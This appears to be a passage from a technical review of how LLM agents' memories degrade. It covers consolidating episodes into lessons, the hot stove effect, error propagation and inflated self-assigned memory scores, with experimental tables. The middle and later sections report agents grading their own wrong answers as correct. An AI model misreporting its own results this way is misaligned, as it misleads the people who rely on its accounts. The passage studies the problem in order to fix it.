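- With raw episodes, it writes no lessons and has the solved puzzles themselves in its context.

GPT-5.4 solved 38.6 per cent of 50 new puzzles without memory and 76.6 per cent with the raw solutions, averaged over ten runs. With lessons that it had updated after each of 400 puzzles, it solved 43.2 per cent, so the lessons preserved only about an eighth of the gain from the raw solutions.

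### The 19 puzzles GPT-5.4 had already solved

Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and fed their correct solutions through the consolidation process. The model then solved only about 54 per cent of the same puzzles. The abstract gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, but the main text and the underlying count (10 of 19 solved) show that it is the success rate.

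In the first experiment, one-pass consolidation also seemed to do almost no harm, as the model still solved 18 of the 19. That result held up less well over ten repetitions, in which the model averaged 70.0 per cent with one-pass lessons and 55.8 per cent with streamed ones. One-pass consolidation was clearly better, but the model's score still fell from 100 per cent.

The 100 per cent figure is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues later expanded the set to 33 puzzles and report that GPT-5.4 had solved each one without memory in at least half of ten runs. If it had solved the original 19 every time and the other 14 half the time, its average would have been 79 per cent, but the reported average is 58.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 solves about 19 of the 50 test puzzles in a typical run without memory, so the original 19 may be the ones it solved in a single run. In that case, some of the drop from 100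 per cent would have appeared in any second run, even without memory. Still, 54 per cent is a poor score for a model that has just learned from the solutions.

The larger set is better evidence of harm because its baseline comes from repeated runs.

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
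| After 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 33 of 33 in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. But if the model had previously solved each puzzle at least half the time, luck can't easily explain why it never solved 11 of them after a single round.

The average hardly changed after that round, so the model must have become more reliable on the other 22 puzzles, which it solved about 83 per cent of the time. Errors of scope would produce this pattern, because a lesson helps the model with the puzzles it fits and makes it worse at the rest.

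### When more experience makes the memory worse

The same study found declines in other environments. On WebShop, Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, a system that turns past trajectories into reusable procedures. The agent scored 0.64 with a memory built from 8 examples but only 0.20 with one built from 128, which was also its score with no memory. The agent's score did not decline this way when its memory held raw trajectories instead. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell.

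Better models didn't clearly escape the problem. The researchers let four of them manage their own memory in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, where they were free to inspect, revise and delete entries. These are the numbers of puzzles solved out of 50:

| Model | No memory | Best result along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
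| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all four models improved, peaked and declined, but the best of several noisy results will usually be higher than the last one even if underlying performance hasn't changed. The same objection applies to their comparison of seven memory systems, which also measures the fall from the peak. GPT-5.5's rise from 39 to 40 is not evidence of improvement by itself.

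Comparing the last column with the first avoids this problem. Together, the models solved 84 of 200 puzzles without memory and 78 after 400 steps. Sonnet 5 did slightly better with its memory, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek did worse. These experiments therefore show no overall benefit from 400 steps of experience, though they don't establish that every model declines.

Context length doesn't explain the losses. When the researchers padded prompts with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

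### How lessons lose their proper scope

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms, beginning with misgrouping, in which the model draws one lesson from episodes that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 solved puzzles from all six families and ended up with a single memory entry, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. The next puzzle required it to erase every object of one colour. With this entry in context, the model looked for a frame and got none of the ten test grids right, although it got all ten right without memory.

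The model can sort puzzles into families after seeing enough of them. When it was free to keep raw examples, it stored some from every family, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. But it often mixed the families when it had to write general lessons from eight new examples at a time.

In the second mechanism, a lesson loses the conditions under which it holds. The researchers had a small model, GPT-5-nano, repeatedly rewrite a set of notes about ALFWorld. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 notes began with advice to light the target with the desk lamp, which helps in only one of the six types of task. The rewrites had also removed a useful note explaining that the agent could cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. An agent succeeded in 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the rewritten notes and 19 with no notes.

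Rules in ExpeL can lose detail in a similar way while the counts used to rank them rise. Every edit raises a rule's count, and the new wording inherits the old total, so a high count doesn't show that the current wording is useful. In one run, the top rule began as specific advice about examining an object with a lamp and had a count of 28. Later edits turned it into advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent would do anyway, and raised its count to 99.

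Sometimes a lesson fails because it lacks a stopping condition. One WebShop procedure advised the agent to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". When the researchers deleted this entry and kept the other seven, one model's successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and another's from 18 to 23. Both models turned pages less than half as often as before. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop in page-turning supports the explanation.

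The third mechanism is overfitting to a narrow range of experience. After a model practiced repeatedly on one family of puzzles, its notes still worked on those puzzles but failed on simple variations. Similarly, a note that an agent wrote with ACE recommended putting a heated mug in the cabinet, although other heating tasks require putting the object somewhere else.

### What happens during an update

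During a streamed update, the model may lose information when it first summarises an episode, rewrite a good entry badly, or let an old mistake influence a new lesson. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do as it updated its memory after each of the 400 puzzles.

| What the model may do | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
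| Add entries only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add entries only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Deleting entries helped, but rewriting them did harm. Hiding the old entries helped most, which suggests that earlier mistakes were shaping later lessons. The benefit of hiding them depended on how often the model updated its memory. When it processed eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old entries didn't help. The model also couldn't avoid duplicating entries it couldn't see, so the memory outgrew the context window.

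The researchers attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0 to 76.6 per cent, to information lost in the first summary. Much of the gap may come from losing the program code. When they gave the model raw solutions described in words, it scored 70.4 per cent, almost the same as with the separate lessons.

### Why this isn't ordinary forgetting

Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when trained on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues argue that consolidation damage is different. It occurs even when the model sees the same tasks repeatedly, and mixing different tasks makes it worse, whereas mixing usually protects a network from forgetting. They also point out that one-pass consolidation does better than streaming the same material, but this is weaker evidence of a difference, because networks also tend to retain more when they learn all their tasks together.

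Their best argument comes from the notes, which lost some useful advice, like the tip about the fridge, but also accumulated false rules and procedures that combined steps from different families. An agent that forgets a lesson performs as it did before learning it, but a distorted lesson can make it fail at a task it would otherwise solve, as with the puzzle about erasing a colour.

Practising old tasks again is a standard remedy for forgetting, but here each new round gives the model another chance to rewrite a sound lesson. A better prompt for the agent using the memory recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent in one test. The prompt, found by an automatic search, instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

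### Raw episodes and the case for abstraction

An agent might do better to keep a log of its past episodes than to consolidate them into general lessons. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing every consolidation method against such a log, which often performs better. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 51.6 per cent of tasks without memory, 75.3 per cent with ACE and 91.1 per cent with the log. The results on AppWorld were closer, and ACE outperformed the log with some models.

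A model had summarised each episode in these logs, and the ALFWorld summaries included strategic advice. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of keeping episodes separate, but not that agents should avoid abstraction altogether.

Concrete episodes can also mislead. *STRATA* (2026) describes a ScienceWorld task about finding a living thing, which an agent without memory could solve. An agent with the Hermes memory system retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal, followed it word for word, and scored −100. *STRATA* reports that abstract lessons are safer than concrete procedures but help less. A survey, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), cites evidence that raw trajectories can harm performance on new tasks where abstract insights do not.

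*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that an agent solved without memory but failed with it. In some cases, a superficially similar memory introduced false assumptions, and in others the agent applied a good practice where it didn't fit. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), agent systems generally don't check whether the assumptions behind a retrieved memory still hold.

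Raw histories also grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to compress them, and their results show that compression can work. GPT-5.4 wrote the original ten ALFWorld notes in a single pass over 768 successful episodes. These notes raised one agent's successes from 19 to 41 out of 48, before GPT-5-nano began rewriting them. In the puzzle experiments, updating the lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one raised the final score from 43.2 to 59.0 per cent. A model that sees more episodes at once is more likely to notice which ones are related.

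Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original episodes and consolidating them selectively. They also suggest letting the model choose when to consolidate, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the main experiments, agents with that choice kept mostly raw episodes and generally did better than agents that had to consolidate every time. But in the ten-run repetition, the choice raised the score from 43.2 to 49.0 per cent when updates came after every puzzle and lowered it from 47.8 to 39.8 per cent when they came after every eight. The published description doesn't make clear whether the agents in those runs could also read their stored episodes.

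A lesson has to keep the conditions under which it holds, whoever decides when to consolidate. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) says that abstraction can remove incidental names and actions but must preserve the assumptions under which the episodes support the insight. Keeping the episodes makes it possible to check those assumptions later. Some systems go further and discard each abstraction after use, as a later section explains.

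Another approach is to store a lesson together with the cases it doesn't cover. A developer can also use those cases to test the lesson before storing it. *STRATA* links procedures that look alike but serve opposite goals, so retrieving one also brings up a warning about the other. The ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 89.8 with links the researchers placed by hand, and to 96.7 with links created by a rule. The system retrieved the right warning in all three trap tasks tested, but the agent's success still depended on whether the model followed the warning.

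## Competency traps and lessons that are never retested

Experience can correct a mistaken lesson only if the agent does something whose result conflicts with it. But an agent reads its lessons before choosing many of its actions. Once it records that a method doesn't work, it stops using the method and gets no more results from it. If that conclusion is wrong, the mistake can last as long as the agent runs, even if the agent learns well from the results it does get. Research on organisations describes two forms of this problem, the competency trap and the hot stove effect.

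### When practice favours the worse method

Levitt and March point out that an organisation learns which procedures to use while also getting better at the ones it uses. In a competency trap, the organisation does well enough with an inferior procedure to keep using it, so it never gets enough practice with a superior procedure to make the superior one worth using. Their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine.

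A formula they cite from aircraft manufacturing shows how wide the gap can become. The labour cost of the nth airframe is approximately

Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ

where C₁ is the cost of the first and a is a constant. Suppose the first use of an old method cost 100 units, the first use of a new one would cost 80, and a is 0.32 for both, so each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about a fifth. After 100 uses, the old method costs about 23 units. The new method looks more than three times as expensive, although it would be a fifth cheaper after equal practice. The organisation would have to use it about 50 times to get its cost down to 23.

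The trap is less stable when the new procedure is much better than the old one. Levitt and March expect more traps where an organisation quickly settles on whichever procedure has worked best so far, and fewer where it quickly improves at using a new one.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows, from exploration, the search for new possibilities. Organisations tend to favour exploitation because its results come sooner and are more certain. Each success also makes the organisation better at what it already does, so exploitation's advantage over exploration grows.

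An agent gets better at a method as it accumulates notes and skills for it. Suppose an agent has updated a company's records through a website for months and has stored 30 lessons about the forms. A direct connection to the database would be faster, but the agent has no notes on it, and its first attempts fail because of details such as date formats. If the agent compares success rates, it will correctly find that the website works better for now.

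March also simulated a group that shares its lessons. Fifty people and a common code each hold beliefs about whether 30 statements are true or false. The people gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code moves towards the beliefs of people who are right about more of the statements than it is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, even where it is wrong, and nothing changes after that. The final beliefs are more accurate when people adopt the code slowly, because the code can improve only by taking beliefs from people who disagree with it.

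Agents that read a shared memory before every task adopt its contents at once, so they may lose this source of correction. But unlike the people in March's model, they also get results from the world. The comparison therefore applies best when a lesson keeps agents from seeing results that would contradict it.

### One failure and no second try

People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, argue that this can result from learning itself, whatever the learner's attitudes. Anyone who learns by repeating what succeeded will drop an option that disappoints early, and will never find out whether the first result was bad luck. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

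Suppose an agent has long used method A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and now tries method B, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If the agent writes "B does not work" after any failure and obeys the note, it has a 30 per cent chance of returning to A for good after one try. Within five tries that chance rises to 83 per cent, because B has only a 17 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

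More trials reduce the problem slowly. If every agent tried B ten times and dropped it after five or fewer successes, 15 per cent of them would still give up the better method. To tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one with the statistical test used for the flaky upload, an agent would need about 356 runs of each method.

The bias remains even if a failure only makes the agent use B less often. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves this for a general class of learners. For example, suppose agents that succeed on their first try of B use it nine more times, while agents that fail use it only once more. The first group records an average success rate of 73 per cent and the second group 35 per cent. The average across all agents is about 62 per cent, below the true rate of 70 per cent. An agent that fails once and then succeeds has a record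 of 50 per cent, so B still looks worse than A.

Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, underestimate an option's value. Reasoning correctly about the results therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the learner's earlier choices determined how many results it got.

Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that an API (a way for programs to request a service) always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent avoids that call from then on, so it never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong. Du adds that such a mistake does more damage the longer the agent runs.

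Du's example is hypothetical, but two experiments described earlier support parts of it. In Nakayashiki's study, some models avoided the better tool after reading the lesson they had written about a chance failure. Each model made only one choice, so the study doesn't show whether it would have returned to that tool later. On the simulated island, an agent that had written in its notes that block placement was unreliable built taller towers after researchers erased that belief. Without its own written advice against placing blocks, it could have tried again and discovered that it could build taller.

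Trying a rejected method once more may correct the hot stove effect, because the method usually works and the agent's estimate of it is wrong. A single retry would probably strengthen a competency trap, because the agent is still bad at the new method and needs a series of attempts to improve. In superstitious learning, the agent keeps repeating an action that makes no difference, so it has to try leaving the action out.

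### A score that rewards frequent use

A memory system can also favour familiar methods through the way it ranks them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several memory designs, including their own adaptation of AutoRefine, a system that maintains a library of skills. The adapted version gives each skill the score

score = [successes / (uses + 0.001)] × ln(1 + uses)

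A skill counts as used when the system places it in the agent's prompt, and as successful when the agent then completes the task. After every second round of training, the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of skills with at least three uses.

| Successes and uses | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 2.77 |
| 31 of 100 | 31% | 1.43 |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 1.39 |

Of these three skills, the system would first delete the one with the perfect record. That skill would need 15 successes in a row to overtake the one that worked 60 times in 100. A skill that has failed both times it was used is safe from deletion because it hasn't reached three uses.

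Discounting short records makes sense because a skill that works half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all of its first three uses. The formula keeps such a skill from immediately outranking one with a long record. But a deleted skill can't build a longer record. The number of uses depends partly on how often a subject comes up, so a reliable skill for a rare kind of task will keep scoring low. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the score did, because the adapted system also wrote and retrieved skills differently from the other designs.

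### Are false successes worse than false failures?

A false failure occurs when an attempt works but the agent records it as a failure. Designers tend to worry more about false successes, where a failed attempt is recorded as a success. In Reflexion, for example, Shinn and colleagues considered it less serious for a test to reject a correct program than to accept a wrong one. The hot stove effect suggests that false failures are more serious in long-lived memories. An agent repeats what it believes succeeded, which may expose a false success, but it avoids what it believes failed, so it is less likely to discover a false failure.

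The harm a mistaken lesson does depends on how many successes the agent loses per task and how long the mistake lasts. Suppose a false success leads the agent to replace A with method C, which really works only 20 per cent of the time. The agent loses an average of 0.4 successes each time it uses C instead of A. If it notices every failure and drops C after the first one, it will use C 1.25 times on average and lose half a success in total. With a false failure that keeps it from using B, the agent loses only 0.1 successes per task, but the loss continues. It reaches half a success after five tasks and ten successes after 100.

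This changes if the agent can't recognise C's failures. A judge that missed an unsaved form the first time will probably miss it again, so C will appear to keep succeeding even though the agent completes 40 fewer tasks in every 100 by using it. False successes can also do harm beyond lowering the success rate, as when an agent changes the wrong guest's booking. False failures are therefore the more persistent problem when feedback is reliable, but false successes are usually worse for an agent that judges itself.

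### When the task forces another try

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which later experience corrected an early conclusion. The paper's system repeatedly condenses an agent's history into shorter messages but keeps the originals. In ALFWorld, the agent's early searches for an apple and a potato used up all its allowed actions without finding either. After it found both kinds of object in later episodes, its memory attributed the early failures to the number of actions that searching takes.

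The tasks made this correction possible because an agent that needs an apple has to look for one, whatever its notes contain. But an agent that can choose between two tools never has to use the rejected one again. This case is also a single example that the researchers selected from their records.

Broader evidence comes from ToolBench, where an agent chooses among 50 APIs. Researchers made 3,086 comparisons of stored items before and after the system condensed its memory. When they detected no use of the API that an item mentioned, the item stayed the same 95.8 per cent of the time, and the system updated a specific value in it 0.1 per cent of the time. When the API had come up and the agent had made the wrong call, the update rate was 3.4 per cent. This is only an association, since unused items may have been correct, but it fits the idea that lessons change mainly through use. ToolBench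 agents also saw the right answer after each task, which agents in ordinary work rarely do, so they could learn about options they had rejected.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to write a call again after it had failed. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the transcript, and the error message made little difference. The experiment tested repetition within a task, not the effect of stored warnings, but a warning that quotes the failed call might have the same effect.

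### What it costs to explore

An agent can avoid the hot stove effect by sometimes trying an option because it has little evidence about it. Wang and colleagues use this approach in the memory design they propose, which chooses among four ways of using past episodes, such as showing them unchanged or drawing warnings from failures. To the average reward of each option, the system adds an exploration bonus of

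c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of similar past attempts it consults, n is the number of those that used the option, and c is 0.5. The bonus is largest for options with few trials. The system also chooses at random one time in ten.

The bonus applies to ways of using memory, not to individual lessons, but the same formula could also lead an agent to retest method B. Suppose the agent has succeeded in 60 of 100 uses of A and failed in its only use of B. With the bonus, A scores 0.71 and B scores 1.07, so the agent tries B again. If B fails a second time, it still scores 0.76 and gets a third trial. A third failure lowers its score to 0.62, and the agent returns to A. Only 2.7 per cent of agents would see B fail in all of its first three trials, compared with the 30 per cent who see it fail on the first. Even those agents would try B again after about 140 more tasks, because B's bonus slowly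 grows while A's shrinks.

In tests with one model on two benchmarks, the selector did better than choosing at random or always using the same kind of guidance. That fits March's argument for balancing exploration and exploitation, but the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bonus.

Exploration wastes effort when the original lesson was right. If B never worked, the agent would lose 1.2 successes on average by trying it two more times, and an agent with 50 such lessons would use 100 tasks to confirm them. A few extra trials would also do little to get an agent out of a competency trap like the one in the manufacturing example, where the new method needed about 50 uses to catch up. Some lessons are too dangerous to test by breaking them. An agent that has learned not to run a certain command on a live database should test that lesson on a copy, if at all.

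## How reuse makes a stored error more influential

When an agent repeats a method that only seemed to succeed, it may store another record with the same mistake in it.

Suppose a sales database keeps cancelled and completed orders in the same table. A user asks how many orders the company completed in March. The agent counts every row for that month, judges its answer correct and saves the query. A month later it retrieves the March query, changes the date to April and saves the new version. If it does this each month, by July the four most similar records in its memory may all contain the mistake. Three of them are copies of the first, though they look like separate confirmations. Error propagation is the effect a stored error has on later tasks when the agent retrieves and follows it.

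### How closely agents follow their records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied three agents that save their own attempts and retrieve the ones most similar to the current task as examples. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital patients' records, AgentDriver plans the next few seconds of a car's path, and the third identifies attacks in the network traffic of internet-connected devices.

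Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the task in the retrieved record, and how similar the agent's new output was to the recorded output. For EHRAgent, they compared the outputs using a program that detects plagiarism in code. When the tasks were very similar, the outputs usually were too, a pattern they call experience-following.

Some of this pattern could appear even if the agents copied nothing, because similar questions tend to have similar answers. Changing only what the records contain gives better evidence of copying.

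### A memory with the errors taken out

Xiong and colleagues made this change with AgentDriver. The agent retrieved the same past tasks as before, but the researchers replaced the path it had planned in each one with the correct path from the driving data. They compared the two versions under three rules for what to store:

- The agent stores every attempt.
- A language model reads each attempt and decides whether it is good enough to store (coarse selection).
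- The agent stores only attempts that came close enough to the correct path (strict selection).

The agent immediately did worse with its own records than with the corrected ones under every storage rule. The gap kept growing when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgments. The gap shrank under strict selection, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records. The run ended at about that point, so this reversal may not mean much.

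Error propagation would produce a growing gap, since the agent follows faulty records and stores the results. But the gap could also grow even if the average record got no worse. As its memory grows, the agent finds records more like its current task and follows them more closely, which helps if the records are correct and does little good if they aren't. The comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

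In another test, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's initial records and didn't let the agent store anything new. Its performance still dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, so bad examples can do considerable harm even when no new errors enter memory.

All three agents did better with strict selection than with coarse selection.

| Agent | Coarse selection | Records stored | Strict selection | Records stored |
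|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 31.4% | 1,881 | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| AgentDriver | 37.0% | 1,161 | 50.9% | 1,178 |
| Network attacks | 60.7% | 1,083 | 63.3% | 860 |

AgentDriver stored almost the same number of records under both rules, so the 14-point difference must come from which attempts it stored. For EHRAgent, coarse selection meant accepting the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. Strict selection relied on the true answers, so these figures show how much accurate verdicts help, but not how an agent without them could improve.

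### Scores that make wrong memories look right

Those three agents choose records by similarity. Other systems also give each memory a score, which can affect how often the system retrieves it or how much the agent trusts it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a language model assigns that score without knowing the true result.

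In their notation, slightly simplified, a memory i has a stored score Qᵢ and a true value Uᵢ, which is 1 if the memory is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its bias is the difference:

bᵢ = Qᵢ − Uᵢ

A wrong memory with a score of 0.8 therefore has a bias of 0.8. Asadolahi and colleagues define the Echo Gap by two conditions: wrong memories are scored too high on average, and the wrong memories with the most inflated scores influence later tasks most often.

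The researchers found clear evidence for the first condition. They had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and save both. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its wrong answers as correct, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 35. The figures were 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 41 per cent for the larger GPT-5.4. The models' answers weren't all checked in the same way, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

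The second condition needs less evidence if a system ranks memories by score. A wrong memory's bias equals its score, so such a system will, by design, reuse the most inflated wrong memories most often.

To calculate how much this matters, Asadolahi and colleagues assume that a system retrieves each memory with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the system prefers high scores, and a lower temperature means a stronger preference. They also assume that every right memory has a score of 1, every wrong one has the same score b, and the agent trusts all retrieved memories equally. With W wrong memories and R right ones, the wrong memories' share of the total influence is

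We^(b/T) / (We^(b/T) + Re^(1/T))

In one example, an agent has 20 wrong memories and 80 right ones, and the temperature is 0.5. If the scores are accurate, each wrong memory has a score of 0 and a weight of e⁰ = 1, while each right one has a score of 1 and a weight of e² ≈ 7.39. The wrong memories' share is then 20 / (20 + 591), or 3.3 per cent. If the agent gives each wrong memory a score of 0.8, its weight rises to e^1.6 ≈ 4.95, and the share rises to 99 / (99 + 591), or 14.4 per cent, about 4.4 times as much. By the theorem, this factor can never exceed e^(b/T), which is 4.95 here.

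The baseline is a memory whose scores are all correct, which an agent that grades itself won't have. If the system ignored the scores, the wrong memories would have 20 per cent of the influence, because they make up 20 per cent of the store. Inflated scores can't raise their share above that in this model, because no wrong memory outscores a right one. But they do remove most of the protection that accurate scores would have given the agent.

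Real scores can be worse than the model allows. In a separate test with 50 factual memories, the self-assigned scores had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking, though with so few memories the difference could be due to chance.

The factor is also a poor measure of harm. Asadolahi and colleagues point out that as the system prefers high scores more strongly, the factor grows, but the wrong memories' share of influence falls in the same example.

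| Temperature | Share with accurate scores | Share with inflated scores | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 17.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 14.4% | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 8.4% | 50 |

At a temperature of 0.2, inflation multiplies the influence of wrong memories by 50, yet they have only half as much influence as at a temperature of 1. Even their inflated score of 0.8 is below 1, and this gap reduces their influence more at the lower temperature, where the system favors high scores more strongly.

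This theorem compares two fixed memories at one moment, so it does not show that the influence of wrong memories grows over time, although the researchers describe the inflation as compounding.

### When the search ignores the score

An inflated score can also do harm in a system that searches only by similarity, as long as the agent sees the score. Asadolahi and colleagues call this the trust channel. Let τ(Q) be the weight that an agent gives to a retrieved memory with score Q. If the weight rises with the score and is above zero even for a score of 0, inflation multiplies the influence of wrong memories by

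τ(b) / τ(0)

For example, if an agent gives three times as much weight to a memory marked "correct" as to one marked "incorrect", marking a wrong memory as correct triples its influence. The wrong memories' share of the total influence rises less than threefold. If an agent had 20 wrong memories and 80 right ones already marked correct, all equally likely to be retrieved, marking the wrong ones as correct too would raise their share from 7.7 to 20 per cent.

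This result follows almost directly from the assumption that agents give more weight to memories with better scores. The mathematics can't show whether they do, or how much more weight they give. If a system uses the score both to retrieve memories and to decide how far to trust them, the score's effects on retrieval and trust multiply.

### Why a stronger judge may not repair the scores

To tell right memories from wrong ones, the system needs evidence about each memory beyond its score. If a right and a wrong memory have the same score, any formula that uses only the score will give both the same new one. Lowering all the scores because they are too high on average therefore wouldn't separate the two.

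Suppose it asks a checker, which gives each memory a score V. The checker's own error is ν = V − U. The system then moves the stored score part of the way towards the checker's score, by a fraction α, so the new bias is

b′ = (1 − α)b + αν

If the checker makes exactly the same errors as the agent, then ν = b and the bias doesn't change, however large the step. A checker can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if it is wrong about different memories than the agent is.

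Asadolahi and colleagues split the checker's error into a part that follows the agent's bias and a part that is unrelated to it, ν = βb + η. At the best step size, the share of the variation in bias that the checker can remove is

(1 − β)²Var(b) / [(1 − β)²Var(b) + Var(η)]

Suppose the variance of the unrelated part is a quarter of the variance of the bias. A checker whose errors don't follow the agent's bias (β = 0) can remove 80 per cent of the variation. With β = 0.5 it can remove 50 per cent, and with β = 0.8 only 14 per cent. At β = 1 or above it can't remove any.

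The researchers' requirement, which they call the Error-Independence Assumption, is that the checker's scores must track the truth and its errors must not track the original bias. They say they have proved this necessary, but their proof rules out only checkers with β of 1 or more. A checker with a lower β can still help somewhat, even if it shares some of the agent's errors.

A stronger model may fail this requirement because it was trained on text similar to the agent's. If many web pages credit a film to the wrong director, both the agent and a larger model judging its memories may repeat the error. The judge can be more accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the memories that need correcting.

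Asadolahi and colleagues tested several checkers on 300 memories written by Claude Haiku 4.5. They lowered the scores of memories that a checker flagged as doubtful, then measured how this changed the correlation between stored scores and the truth, which started at 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the bias | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Change after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
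| Haiku, answering repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Haiku, told to find fault | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Checker with retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models were more accurate, but the two larger models' errors matched Haiku's bias more closely than the smallest model's did. Combining the judges didn't help either, because averaging can't remove an error they share. When all three agreed on a verdict, they were right only 21 per cent of the time.

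Still, the results improved with each step up in size. The repair with GPT-5.4 probably helped, since it raised the correlation in 94 per cent of the random resamples that the researchers drew to measure uncertainty. So the experiment doesn't show that an even stronger judge would fail.

The memory was also unusually bad. Haiku had marked 144 of its 300 answers as correct, but only 15 of those were. The checker with retrieved evidence demoted 123 of the 129 wrong ones and none of the 15 right ones. When Asadolahi and colleagues applied their criterion to part of the data, it selected the checker that was best on the rest. But this checker was so far ahead of the others that most sensible criteria would have selected it too.

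### Correcting the scores on a database task

The researchers then tested whether better scores improve an agent's work. They used the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a larger benchmark in which an agent answers questions by writing database queries in SQL. The official grader runs the agent's query and a reference query and compares the results.

For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar earlier episodes and saw whether it had marked each one as correct. It then planned and wrote a query, graded it without seeing the reference answer, and saved the episode whatever the grade. It marked 76 per cent of its wrong queries as correct, along with 90 per cent of its right ones.

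A second version of the agent used a correction method called LUCID. This method changes a memory's mark from correct to incorrect if the query has any of these faults:

- The query fails, takes too long, or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- It searches for a name or similar text that isn't in the question, such as "Boston" when the user asked about Chicago. This suggests that the agent copied it from another record.

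LUCID does not require the reference answer or another call to a language model, and it does not change the text of the memory. A third version of the agent had no memory. The researchers ran the two versions with memory on the questions in two random orders, called seeds.

| Agent | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
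| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory did better than no memory, even though the agent had accepted about three quarters of its own mistakes. The gain was only 1.6 points, or about 25 questions, and the researchers report no confidence interval for it. If its uncertainty was similar to that of the LUCID comparison, the gain in seed 0 could easily be chance.

LUCID added 1.9 points with one seed (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 with the other (2.1 to 5.6). Both intervals exclude zero, but two seeds are too few to tell how much the gain depends on the order of the questions.

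This is the study's best evidence that inflated scores do harm, because the two agents with memory differed only in how they marked some of their memories. It doesn't show that LUCID succeeded because of unrelated errors. LUCID also gave the agent the new information that certain queries had failed or returned nothing, and a self-grader that fully used it might have done as well.

In each seed, about 93 per cent of the memories LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with roughly 46 per cent of all memories. If demoting a wrong memory gains g on average and demoting a right one loses h, then demoting flagged memories helps overall when the share of flags that are right exceeds h / (g + h). This threshold is 50 per cent if the gain and loss are equal, and 80 per cent if the loss is four times as large.

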